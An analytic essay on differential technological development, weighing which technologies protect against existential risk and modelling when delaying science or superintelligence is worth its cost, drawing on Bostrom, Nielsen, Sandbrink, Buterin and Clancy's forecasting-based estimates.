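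A novel is weak evidence, though it is plausible that cruelty drives some people to extremes. Even if it does, the effect on total risk might be small. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would destroy civilisation might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because one person with a sufficiently powerful technology is enough. By the same logic, doubling their number would not raise the risk much. Ćirković's point matters more for dangers that require many attackers, such as easy nukes, than for a virus that one person could release.

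Bostrom's practical suggestions are much milder than his panopticon. He would start by tracking sensitive materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. These measures would require monitoring only some thousands of specialists. He warns that they would cover only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

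## Whether anyone can tell in advance which technologies protect

Bostrom wanted governments to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which requires someone to sort technologies into the two groups, preferably before they exist. CFC gases show how difficult that is. Around 1930, manufacturers began using them in refrigerators in place of chemicals such as ammonia, which can poison people if it leaks. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist Nielsen (2024) counts this change as a case of the market reducing a risk. An official sorting technologies at the time would have classed CFCs as protective, and chemists did not warn until 1974 that they could damage the ozone layer.

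### The Collingridge dilemma

By then a large industry depended on CFCs. The British scholar David Collingridge described this pattern, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become part of daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Differential Technology Development* adds that the people affected by a technology seldom know about it when they could influence it most.

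Collingridge advised decision-makers to expect mistakes and to prefer technologies that are easy to correct or abandon. A city can reroute its buses more easily than its railways, for example. His advice is also a reason to be wary of anything that copies itself, because nobody can recall it. But the advice works only if people survive their mistakes, so it cannot replace foresight where the first mistake could be an existential catastrophe.

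### Safety technologies, defences and substitutes

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues tried to make Bostrom's policy usable by governments and research funders. They defined three kinds of technology that reduce the risk from another technology. Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples of each.

| Kind | How it reduces the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology | Coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon |
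| Defensive | Leaves the risky technology as it is but limits the damage | A vaccine against a whole class of viruses |
| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

These definitions make sorting easier because they compare one technology with another. People only have to decide whether a particular vaccine would protect against a particular kind of virus, not whether vaccines are good for the world in general.

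Each kind can still fail. American officers resented the coded locks introduced in the 1960s, and Sandberg reports that crews may have set the codes to a row of zeros. He concludes that safety features often achieve little when engineers add them late. A substitute can also bring a new danger, as CFCs did.

Sandbrink and his co-authors treat delaying or halting a risky technology as one option among several. The policy is useful only if people can foresee or identify a technology's effects and can change when it arrives relative to others. So delaying a virus experiment for three years makes sense if a broad vaccine could be ready by then, but achieves little otherwise. They also call their approach only "one lens", meaning that any proposal it produces needs a wider review. Sandbrink et al. (2024) later renamed the approach in *Risk-sensitive innovation* but kept both conditions.

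In a summary of the original paper, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues added that the policy can still help after a harmful technology has spread. Energy is the best example. It is now widely known that burning coal harms the climate, and although governments cannot quickly abolish it, they have helped make its replacements cheap. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to about 11 percent of the original.

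This partly avoids Collingridge's dilemma, because people who cannot remove an established technology can still speed up its replacement. It works for harm that builds up slowly, but it would not help against a virus that one laboratory could release next year.

### When people can foresee harm

Experts have sometimes been badly wrong about new inventions. Hiram Maxim, who invented an early machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces scatter radar waves. Military censors, who had the expertise and a strong motive to recognise a military secret, saw no value in the work and let him publish it. American engineers then used a translation to design stealth aircraft.

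Sandberg still thinks prediction is often possible. It is easiest when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature. Long before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists knew it would be far more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. Similarly, an experiment meant to make a virus spread more easily is plainly dangerous if it succeeds. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly, since people can learn from the early versions.

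Encryption is a current example of putting the defence first. A powerful enough quantum computer could break most of the codes that now protect bank transfers and private messages. Nobody has built one yet, but mathematicians know what it could do and have designed codes to resist it. The American standards agency published the first of these for general use in 2024. The defence may still come too late for some secrets, because spies can store coded messages now and read them once such a computer exists.

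Funding protective research has an advantage over restraint because a project needs only one willing funder, while a ban on a dangerous experiment can fail if a single laboratory disagrees. If each of ten funders independently had a 30 percent chance of recognising a good project, there would be a 97 percent chance that at least one would support it. But needing only one funder also makes it easier for projects that only look protective to get funded. If each funder independently had a 5 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous project for a protective one, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one of the ten would do so.

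### How growing investment changes the balance

A technology that favours attackers today may favour defenders later, even if its basic design stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled how ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws change as both sides invest more. In both models, growing investment helps the attacker while the two sides are spending little, and helps the defender once they are spending a lot.

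In an invasion, a small army cannot guard a long border, so the attacker can gather its troops at a gap. When both armies are large, the defender can cover the whole border.

A simplified calculation shows how the same reversal can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten hidden flaws. Attackers and defenders have the same chance *p* of finding any given flaw, and the defenders repair every flaw they find. The attackers succeed if they find at least one flaw that the defenders have missed, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

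| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attackers can break in |
|---|---|
| 5% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 99% | 9% |

Better tools for finding flaws would at first make this program much less secure. Once the tools could find nearly every flaw, defenders would repair almost all of them and attackers would have few left to use. Anyone classifying the tools in advance would need to know how good they would become and how quickly. The result also depends on owners installing the repairs, which many do slowly.

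Biology may not follow this pattern. A computer program has a limited number of flaws, and one repair can protect every copy, but an attacker could keep designing new biological viruses, each of which might need a new vaccine. Air filters and protective clothing work against many germs at once, so they are a safer investment for a government that cannot predict which virus it will face.

Improving defences does not always make countries safer, either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They fare best when defence has a large advantage, because they can deter each other without arming heavily. They fare worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and less destructive.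 A small improvement in defence from that point could therefore leave both states worse off. This part of the model would not apply to weapons that could end civilisation, because even a quick war with them would be catastrophic.

Missile defence shows that rivals' reactions can matter more than the equipment. Nielsen discusses the shield that President Reagan proposed in the 1980s to protect the United States from Soviet missiles. Many analysts feared that a country behind such a shield would worry less about retaliation and be more willing to strike first, and that its rival might then do something rash. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a criticism of efforts to speed up defensive technology, argues more generally that technologies have no built-in balance between attack and defence, and that peace depends more on statecraft than on invention. But it makes a partial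 exception for AI and especially biotechnology, where some defensive work looks very promising if done carefully. The exception is reasonable. Better hospital ventilation, for example, also protects people from natural diseases and gives other governments little reason to fear an attack.

### Whether superintelligence should come first

In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among both the technologies most worth promoting and the possible causes of extinction. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point. If superintelligence arrived before advanced nanotechnology, it could advise governments and help them build defences against nanotechnology more quickly, so the world would spend less time exposed to destructive self-copying machines. Advanced nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was that it could help scientists copy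 human minds into computers, which some people might consider a better route to superintelligence than programming one.

The argument depends on superintelligence being equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Suppose nanotechnology has an 8 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if humanity faces it alone, and a 1 percent chance if a safe superintelligence is there to help. If the chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence is *s* and from nanotechnology is *n*, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *n*). The table below uses these invented figures.

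| Order of arrival | Superintelligence equally dangerous early or late (10%) | More dangerous if early (20%, falling to 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence first | 11% | 21% |
| Nanotechnology first | 17% | 17% |

Bostrom's order is better in the first case and worse in the second. The second is plausible because researchers could use the extra time to learn how to control a superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom still saw a case for developing superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, but he gave much more attention to the problem of control, which he wanted researchers to work on faster than AI capabilities. By 2019 his definition of the wider policy also placed special emphasis on slowing technologies that raise existential risk. That emphasis would apply to AI if he thought the danger of its early arrival outweighed its protective value.

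The original comparison has also become less relevant. Free-living nanoscale replicators still do not exist, while AI has advanced quickly. Superintelligence may well come first, as Bostrom wanted, but the danger it was supposed to remove now looks more distant than the danger from AI itself. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord considered AI the largest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years.

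Nielsen doubts that many people would now call building superintelligence a protective project. He suspects that people classify technologies based on what they worry about most, which was nanotechnology in 2002 and is now AI. He also points out that superintelligence could help attackers more than defenders, in which case it would increase the other risks. Yet he has come to think it at least plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to develop adequate protection.

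AI could also increase other dangers before it is capable enough to solve them. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that more capable language models, without new safeguards, would make a human-caused epidemic about five times as likely. These models would fall far short of superintelligence. Bostrom compares the world before and after superintelligence but leaves out the period in between, when many people may have powerful AI systems but nobody has a reliable superintelligent adviser.

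Sandberg thinks that people can judge protective technologies best when those technologies act directly on one problem, and that general-purpose technologies are especially hard to predict. Superintelligence would be the most general technology ever built, so predictions of its overall effect are a poor basis for deciding when it should arrive, even leaving aside the harms of waiting.

### Ambiguous cases and partial answers

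Nielsen asks whether "protective" is a useful category at all, based on several examples that include superintelligence and missile shields. A country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack may deter war, but it relies on weapons that can also start one. Brain-computer implants might help people keep up with advanced AI, or help a government or company control those people. Some people see spraying particles into the upper atmosphere as protection against global warming, but it might disrupt the Indian monsoon, and Bostrom warned against versions that would let individuals alter the climate on their own.

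Nielsen's examples include even vaccines, which he thinks are protective on balance. A government that secretly vaccinated its own people could more easily use the disease as a weapon. Sharing the vaccine would remove that advantage, so the danger here depends on who has access to it. His examples show that labeling a whole technology protective or dangerous is often too crude, but they don't show whether officials can judge particular projects whose owners and terms of use are known.

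Nielsen recommends that several independent groups regularly evaluate such projects. He also suggests studying which past inventions had surprising consequences, and wonders whether prediction markets, where people bet on future events, could help. These markets could help with questions such as whether a vaccine will work, but since nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, they could do little to estimate the chance of extinction.

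He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, because an imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. In his view, public opposition to nuclear power made some reactor designs so expensive to develop that companies never built them, even though no law singled them out. He leaves open whether this was good for humanity. If it kept coal plants running, opponents may have slowed a safer substitute while believing they were stopping a danger.

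Nielsen's account of when markets supply safety is a more practical guide to protective work than a list of good technologies. After the first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, suffered fatal crashes in the 1950s, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft, because passengers could see the danger and would not pay to face it. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to measure or falls on strangers. Public money therefore does more good when spent on safety that customers will not pay for, such as monitoring sewage for new viruses, than on improvements that companies would make anyway.

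Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, also supports speeding up safety. Bostrom emphasised that bans are hard to enforce, whereas Crawford argues that people want most of the risky technologies because they are valuable, so the aim should be to have them safely. He thinks technology tends to create risk when its makers pursue only power, speed or profit, and that it creates safety when they make safety a goal.

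He also acknowledges that people are bad at foreseeing danger. When X-rays were new, people panicked about men seeing through women's clothes, but nobody worried about burns or cancer. Even a correct warning may change little. Alexander Fleming predicted that bacteria would become resistant to antibiotics, and doctors overprescribed them anyway.

Crawford's approach suits aircraft, medicines and perhaps AI, because people want them for many good purposes. It is less useful for a mirror bacterium, since hardly anyone needs one and a safe version may be impossible. It also leaves a problem of timing, because if engineers can make an AI system powerful in two years but need five to make it safe, anyone who wants a safe version has a reason to delay the powerful one.

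Safety research can also increase risk. Nielsen thinks some work on making AI follow human intentions has plausibly sped up the development of superintelligence. Training that makes a chatbot more obedient also makes it easier to sell, and the income pays for more powerful models.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a programme for favouring defence in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic and "acc" for acceleration. He wants more work on technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics, secure software and tools that help people check false claims. His programme answers part of Nielsen's worry about ownership, because a government cannot easily turn an air filter against its citizens.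 Bostrom's surveillance system, by contrast, would give its operators enormous power even if it worked as he hoped.

Air filters will not stop a hostile superintelligence, however, and Buterin later considered stronger measures. In 2025 he suggested making AI developers and users legally liable for harm. If that proved insufficient, governments could get ready to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent at a critical moment, for a year or two, to give people more time to prepare. His programme therefore still includes a restriction on the technology he considers most dangerous. A system able to switch off most of the world's advanced chips would also be a form of central control, though he proposed dividing that control among several international bodies.

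### Who decides

All these proposals require someone to judge which risks are worth taking. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that a small group with unusual values has framed that choice. They cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90 percent of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. They add that the main centres for studying existential risk are at a few elite universities and rely heavily on very rich donors.

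Cremer and Kemp think these values affect which technologies count as protective. Ord considered AI the greatest danger, but he recommended research into making advanced AI safe and did not call for a moratorium. Cremer and Kemp suspect he either assumed advanced AI was inevitable or wanted it for its potential benefits. Someone content with a future of modest technology might see much less reason to build it. They also warn of "response risk", the danger that a measure meant to prevent catastrophe will do more harm than good, and mention Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance as a possible example. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly and ordinary people to help decide which risks to accept.

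A defender of Bostrom or Ord can reply that a group's makeup does not show that its conclusions are wrong. Cremer and Kemp accept this but argue that relying on one unusual moral outlook is risky when nobody knows which outlook is right. Their point resembles Bostrom's own unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. That is a good reason to consult people who are less hopeful about a technology.

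Another reply is that many decisions do not depend on disputed values. Cremer and Kemp themselves expect most people to agree that extinction is bad, and a vaccine against a wide range of viruses would reduce suffering, which is good on almost any moral view. Sandberg observes that people often disagree about whether a technology is good but less about what would make it safer. The criticism is therefore strongest for superintelligence, radical life extension and permanent bans, where people's judgements depend on the kind of future they want.

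Ord responds to such disagreements by proposing that humanity first make itself safe and then take a long time to consider which future would be best. Cremer and Kemp object that people cannot protect humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is. They are right about dystopias, since people may disagree about whether a stable and contented society is dystopian. Their objection is less persuasive about extinction, which would leave no one to continue the discussion.

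Public participation has limits too. A citizens' assembly in 1930 would have been no better than a committee of chemists at predicting what CFCs would do to the ozone layer. This suggests that experts should estimate the danger and the public should decide how much of it to accept. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence follows this division, since its prohibition would end only with both scientific agreement and public support. But its signatories did not specify who would determine whether either condition had been met.

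## What delay costs and when it is worth paying

To decide how much danger to accept, people need to know what they would lose by waiting. They would go without benefits such as new medicines and stay exposed to any dangers that the delayed technology could have removed. Whether a delay is worth these losses depends first on the kind of risk it is meant to reduce.

### State risk and step risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk builds up for as long as people remain vulnerable. Asteroid strikes are an example, because every year brings another chance of being hit. A step risk comes from a one-time transition, such as switching on the first superintelligence.

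Waiting adds to state risk, but it lowers step risk only if people use the time to prepare, for example by learning how to control a superintelligence.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. Natural risks add little to the danger of waiting, since Ord put them at about one in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percent a year. Human-made risks add more, but still not much. Ord put the total risk this century at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, which leaves about one in 15 for everything else, or less than 0.1 percent a year. On these figures, waiting would do more harm than good only if safety research progressed at well under a tenth of the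 speed McAleese assumed. But nobody knows how to measure how much a year of safety research lowers the risk.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) examines when to deploy AGI (artificial general intelligence, which could do most intellectual work as well as people can). In the model, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety research would raise the chance of a safe transition by a larger proportion than another year of state risk would lower the chance of reaching it. For example, if a year's research would raise the chance of a safe transition from 80 percent to 80.4 percent, the proportional gain is 0.5 percent. Waiting that year is worthwhile if other dangers carry a risk of 0.2 percent a year, but not if they carry a risk of 1 percent.

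Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to take a risk of a few percent. He also warned that it would be rational for people who care mainly about their own survival to take even larger risks. Given better safety techniques, they might launch sooner, so spreading such techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

Some technologies create a lasting danger instead of a single risky step. A cheap method of making new viruses would endanger people until somebody found a defence. Delaying the method by a year would spare them a year of danger, even if nobody used that year to prepare, as long as the defence was not delayed too.

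### The case for safety over speed

Transhumanists have a particular reason to dislike delay, because they expect so much from the future. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. He assumed that 10 billion people could live around each of the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, for a total of 10²³ people at a time. Each century of delay therefore prevents about that many possible lives, or more than ten trillion a second.

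Bostrom nonetheless concluded that anyone who wants to maximise the total wellbeing of everyone who will ever live should put safety before speed whenever the two conflict. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses far less of the future than extinction, which loses all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he estimated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

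The argument holds even if humans never leave Earth. Bostrom later cited the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only extinction would prevent all later history. If a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, extinction would prevent at least 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

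Nobody can detect a change that small, or even be sure of its direction. A rule meant to lower the risk by a millionth of a point might raise it by as much if it drove researchers to a less careful country. The calculation is a good reason to care about existential risk, but it is little help in choosing between measures whose effects are uncertain.

The claim that a percentage point of safety is worth ten million years' delay also depends on counting lives in the distant future as much as present ones. If people valued everything one percent less for each year they had to wait for it, postponing the whole future by a year would reduce its value by one percent. A percentage point of safety would then be worth only about one year's delay.

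Many people also doubt that failing to create someone harms anyone. On a person-affecting view, our duties are mainly to people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do. Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would shorten each living person's life by an average of 40 years, which on this view makes it comparable to poverty or disease. He added that some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from radical life extension if it came soon. Someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of everyone dying in a catastrophe.

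### Superintelligence and people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out that balance in detail. It counts only people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day, and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. Its conclusions favour speed much more than those of *Astronomical Waste*, but Bostrom had already said in 2003 that a person-affecting view would have this effect.

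In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the probability of failure is *x*, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

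That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If success added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33 percent. Discounting future years at 3 percent, a rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, would lower the original 97 percent to about 44 percent, or to 72 percent if life afterwards were twice as good. The calculation also relies on average years of life. At a risk just below 97 percent, almost every launch would kill everyone, and the average would be high only because a few launches gave the survivors enormously long lives. As Bostrom acknowledges, few people would accept even a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

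Bostrom then gave people the option of waiting while researchers made the technology safer. He assumed that this work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Without discounting, the best waiting time in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is negative, waiting does not help. The formula gives these waiting times:

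| Risk of launching today | Research removes 1% of remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 4 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 5 years |

Waiting achieves little when research is very slow, and people do not need to wait long when it is very fast. The table also shows that the best policy depends heavily on how quickly research reduces the risk, which nobody knows. With a 50 percent risk, it is best to launch at once if research removes 1 percent of the risk each year, but to wait nine years if it removes 10 percent.

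Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can test the finished system. He therefore suggests moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing before wide use, usually for months or a few years. The plan relies on developers stopping just when they have something extremely valuable to sell. He notes that the leading companies are only a few months apart, so none could pause for long on its own without losing its lead.

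The best date is also earlier for people who are old, ill or poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait, than for healthy young people. Each advance in ordinary medicine reduces the harm from delaying AI. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. This is a good argument for restricting AI without restricting medical research.

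He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Governments might exempt military projects. Computer hardware could keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once the pause ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. In a preface to the online post of the paper, he explained that he had also planned to examine what timing would minimise existential risk, but had left that out for length. Readers who also care about future generations therefore get no answer from the paper.

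### A year of science against a year of danger

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asked whether an extra year of science does more good than harm if it also brings dangerous biotechnology a year closer. Clancy, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compared the world as it is with one that pauses all science for a year.

He counted gains in income and health, estimating that a year of science makes everyone's income 0.25 percent higher in every later year and that science accounts for about 56 percent of the rise in life expectancy. These benefits arrive slowly, whereas an engineered virus could cross borders within weeks. New knowledge takes about 20 years to become technology in rich countries and another 54 years to reach the average person in the world.

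Clancy assumed a 2 percent chance each year that something such as advanced AI or a nuclear war would change the world so much that present trends no longer applied, so he gave less weight to distant benefits. He still concluded that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, before subtracting any harm from new weapons.

The harm comes from what he calls the "time of perils", when small groups will be able to make viruses deadlier than any in nature. He assumed this period would begin around 2038 and that a one-year pause in science would delay it by a year.

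Clancy compared gains and losses using a simplified family. A child is born just as the danger begins, and everyone then has an extra yearly chance *d* of dying from an engineered virus. If the danger starts a year early, the child is exposed for one more year. The child's death would also prevent a grandchild's birth, so two lifetimes of wellbeing would be lost, and the expected loss is 2*d* lifetimes. If the grandchild is born, the extra year of science improves that life by about 0.125 percent through income and 0.261 percent through better health. Gains and losses are equal when 2*d* is 0.386 percent, or *d* is about 0.19 percent.

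In his full model, the break-even point is extra deaths of about 0.15 percent of humanity a year, or 0.13 percent with a more realistic treatment of health. A rate of 0.15 percent is very high, equivalent to an engineered plague that kills half of humanity about once every 320 years.

### The forecasting tournament

To estimate the danger, Clancy used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. About half of its 170 participants were "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in short-term forecasting, and the rest were experts on particular dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group and then with the other group, and could revise them at each stage. The median superforecaster put the chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within a five-year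 period by 2100 at 4 percent, and the median expert put it at about 10 percent.

Clancy converted these and other answers into yearly risks during the dangerous period.

| Added yearly risk | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from an engineered pandemic | 0.0021% | 0.0385% | About 20 |
| Human extinction | 0.00016% | 0.023% | About 140 |

Even the death rate forecast by the experts is only a quarter of the break-even point. So if engineered viruses could kill many people but never end civilisation, an extra year of science would be worth having on either forecast, though deaths at the experts' rate would still cancel almost a third of its benefits.

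The conversion required many assumptions. For example, Clancy assumed that pandemics killing anywhere from 10 percent of people to nearly everyone would kill 20 percent on average. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part, so a few different answers could have moved their median. Nobody will be able to check most of the forecasts for decades.

Pausing science might also fail to postpone the danger. Researchers may already have published the discoveries attackers need, so that attackers are waiting only for AI or better equipment to help them use those discoveries. If so, the pause would mean losing cures and income without making anyone safer.

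### How the value of the future changes the answer

Extinction changes the calculation because it destroys everything that would have come later. Clancy measured that loss in units equal to one year of wellbeing for everyone now alive. He then worked out how valuable the future beyond the present era would have to be to justify pausing science.

| Forecast of extinction risk | A pause is worthwhile if the future is worth more than |
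|---|---|
| Experts | About 95 to 470 years of present welfare |
| Superforecasters | About 19,000 to 91,000 years of present welfare |

The lower figure in each row comes from the more realistic treatment of health. With that treatment and the experts' forecasts, an extra year of science brings benefits worth about eight days of present welfare, after subtracting deaths from smaller pandemics. A 0.023 percent chance of losing 95 years is an expected loss of the same size. If the future is worth 9,500 years, and the assumptions about science and viruses stay the same, the expected loss is 100 times the gain.

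The economist Tyler Cowen has said that he expects roughly 10 billion people to live on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. Someone with that view would have good reason to pause science if they believed the experts, but would probably let it continue if they believed the superforecasters. Expecting people to become richer makes a pause somewhat more attractive. Clancy assumes that each extra dollar matters less to a richer person, so people with ten times the income have only about 2.2 times the welfare. Anyone who sees even a one-in-a-trillion chance that humanity will settle the galaxy might pause science on either forecast, because the possible population is so large.

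Discounting, however, weakens the case for a pause. With the more realistic treatment of health, the experts' forecast would justify a pause at any discount rate below about 1.4 percent a year, while the superforecasters' would require a rate below about 0.05 percent. American government guidance from 2023 recommended 1.1 percent for the most distant effects. Based on that rate alone, an official would favour a pause if they believed the experts but not if they believed the superforecasters.

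Clancy trusts the superforecasters more. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts, and so perhaps understood the arguments best, tended to expect less existential risk. He also suspects the experts are pessimistic in general, because participants who worried more about AI also gave higher estimates for unrelated risks. The third most worried about AI gave a 0.14 percent chance that a natural event such as an asteroid would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01 percent. Experts in an earlier study had also expected between about one and five biological attacks from 2013 to 2022, and apparently only one occurred.

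These are reasons to lower the experts' figure, but they do not justify dividing it by 140. Predicting other people's opinions is different from predicting a catastrophe, and a decade with one attack is very little evidence about the risk of extinction.

Clancy gives the superforecasters a 75 percent chance of being right and the experts 25 percent. If the experts are right, he thinks there is a 50 percent chance that new discoveries are still needed for the danger to arrive, and a 50 percent chance that faster science would not end it sooner. He multiplies 25 percent by 50 percent twice and gets about a 6 percent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

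A 6 percent chance can still justify a pause if the stakes are high enough. Six percent of the experts' extinction figure is about 0.0014 percent a year, roughly nine times the superforecasters' estimate. Leaving aside the possibility that faster science would reduce the danger, a pause would be worthwhile for anyone who valued the future at more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. Clancy recognises the problem but is reluctant to apply a model so far beyond historical experience. That caution is sensible, but it means his 6 percent does not show that faster science is good on balance.

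His results apply less to narrow restrictions, because he modelled a pause in all science. He counted benefits from every field, but the danger comes from a small part of biology. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with exceptions for unusually dangerous work such as gain-of-function research. This advice depends on people being able to separate the two, which von Neumann denied was possible.

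### When growth shortens the danger

Some economists think faster growth could reduce existential risk. In a 2016 paper, "Life and Growth", Charles Jones argued that as people become richer, they care less about extra consumption and more about staying alive. A wealthy society should therefore move research money from raising incomes to protecting lives, even if growth slows. Clancy lists signs that rich countries have begun to do this, including the rising share of research devoted to health and the rising cost of complying with safety rules. In Jones's model, growth competes with safety for researchers but is not dangerous.

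Leopold Aschenbrenner extended the idea in a 2020 model in which a larger economy can create more danger each year, but a rich enough society spends so much on safety that the danger eventually declines. Humanity may now be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for adequate protection. If so, faster growth would increase the danger each year but shorten the dangerous period. In a later version with the economist Philip Trammell, he stressed that stopping growth is unsafe once a dangerous technology exists, because the danger remains and better defences never arrive.

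Faster growth can lower total risk if it shortens the dangerous period without raising the yearly risk too much. As an invented example, slow growth might leave a society facing a 0.2 percent risk each year for 50 years, a total of about 9.5 percent. If faster growth halved the period to 25 years but raised the yearly risk to 0.3 percent, the total would fall to about 7.2 percent. If it raised the yearly risk to 0.5 percent, the total would be about 11.8 percent, which is worse than under slow growth.

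There is some evidence that research moves towards new threats. Clancy notes that the main American institute for infectious disease received large funding increases after the AIDS epidemic began and again when officials feared bioterrorism. About 5 percent of new academic papers published after May 2020 concerned Covid-19. The tournament's experts expected the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic to fall after 2050, from about 0.4 to 0.1 percent, even if AI had not transformed the world by then.

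But unlike AIDS and Covid-19, an extinction-level virus would not leave plenty of people alive to respond. The growth models also assume that somebody weighs safety for the whole society, but the free-rider problem between countries could keep even a richer world from buying enough protection.

Speeding up science in general is also a weak way to improve safety. Clancy expects the dangerous period to last about 50 years on average, because he gives the present era a 2 percent chance of ending each year. Starting it a year early therefore adds about 2 percent to the total exposure. To compensate, faster science would have to reduce the yearly extinction risk by about 2 percent. Judging by science's effect on ordinary causes of death, he estimates that a year of it would reduce the risk by only 0.26 percent. Research aimed directly at defences might reduce the risk much more, and unlike a general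 speed-up, it need not lead to the weapons sooner.

### A restriction compared with a halt

The same method can compare restricting one field with halting all science. In an invented example, halting science would sacrifice 100 units of benefits and lower existential risk by 1 percentage point, while restricting one dangerous field would sacrifice 4 units and lower it by 0.6 points. For each choice, dividing the lost benefits by the reduction in risk gives the minimum value the future must have for that choice to be worthwhile.

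| Choice | Cost | Reduction in risk | Break-even value of the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict one field | 4 | 0.6 points | About 667 |
| Halt all science | 100 | 1 point | 10,000 |
| Go from the restriction to the halt | 96 more | 0.4 points more | 24,000 |

If the future is worth 5,000 units, the restriction is worthwhile and the halt is not. At 15,000, both are better than doing nothing, but the restriction has a net gain of 86 units and the halt only 50. The halt becomes the better choice only above 24,000, because most of the additional benefits it gives up would come from research that was never very dangerous. Showing that a halt is better than doing nothing therefore doesn't show that it is better than a restriction.

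The restriction's advantage depends on enforcement. If people evade it so widely that it removes only 0.02 points of risk, the break-even value rises to 20,000. A fully effective halt would then cause smaller losses per point of risk removed, even though its total losses would be 25 times as large.

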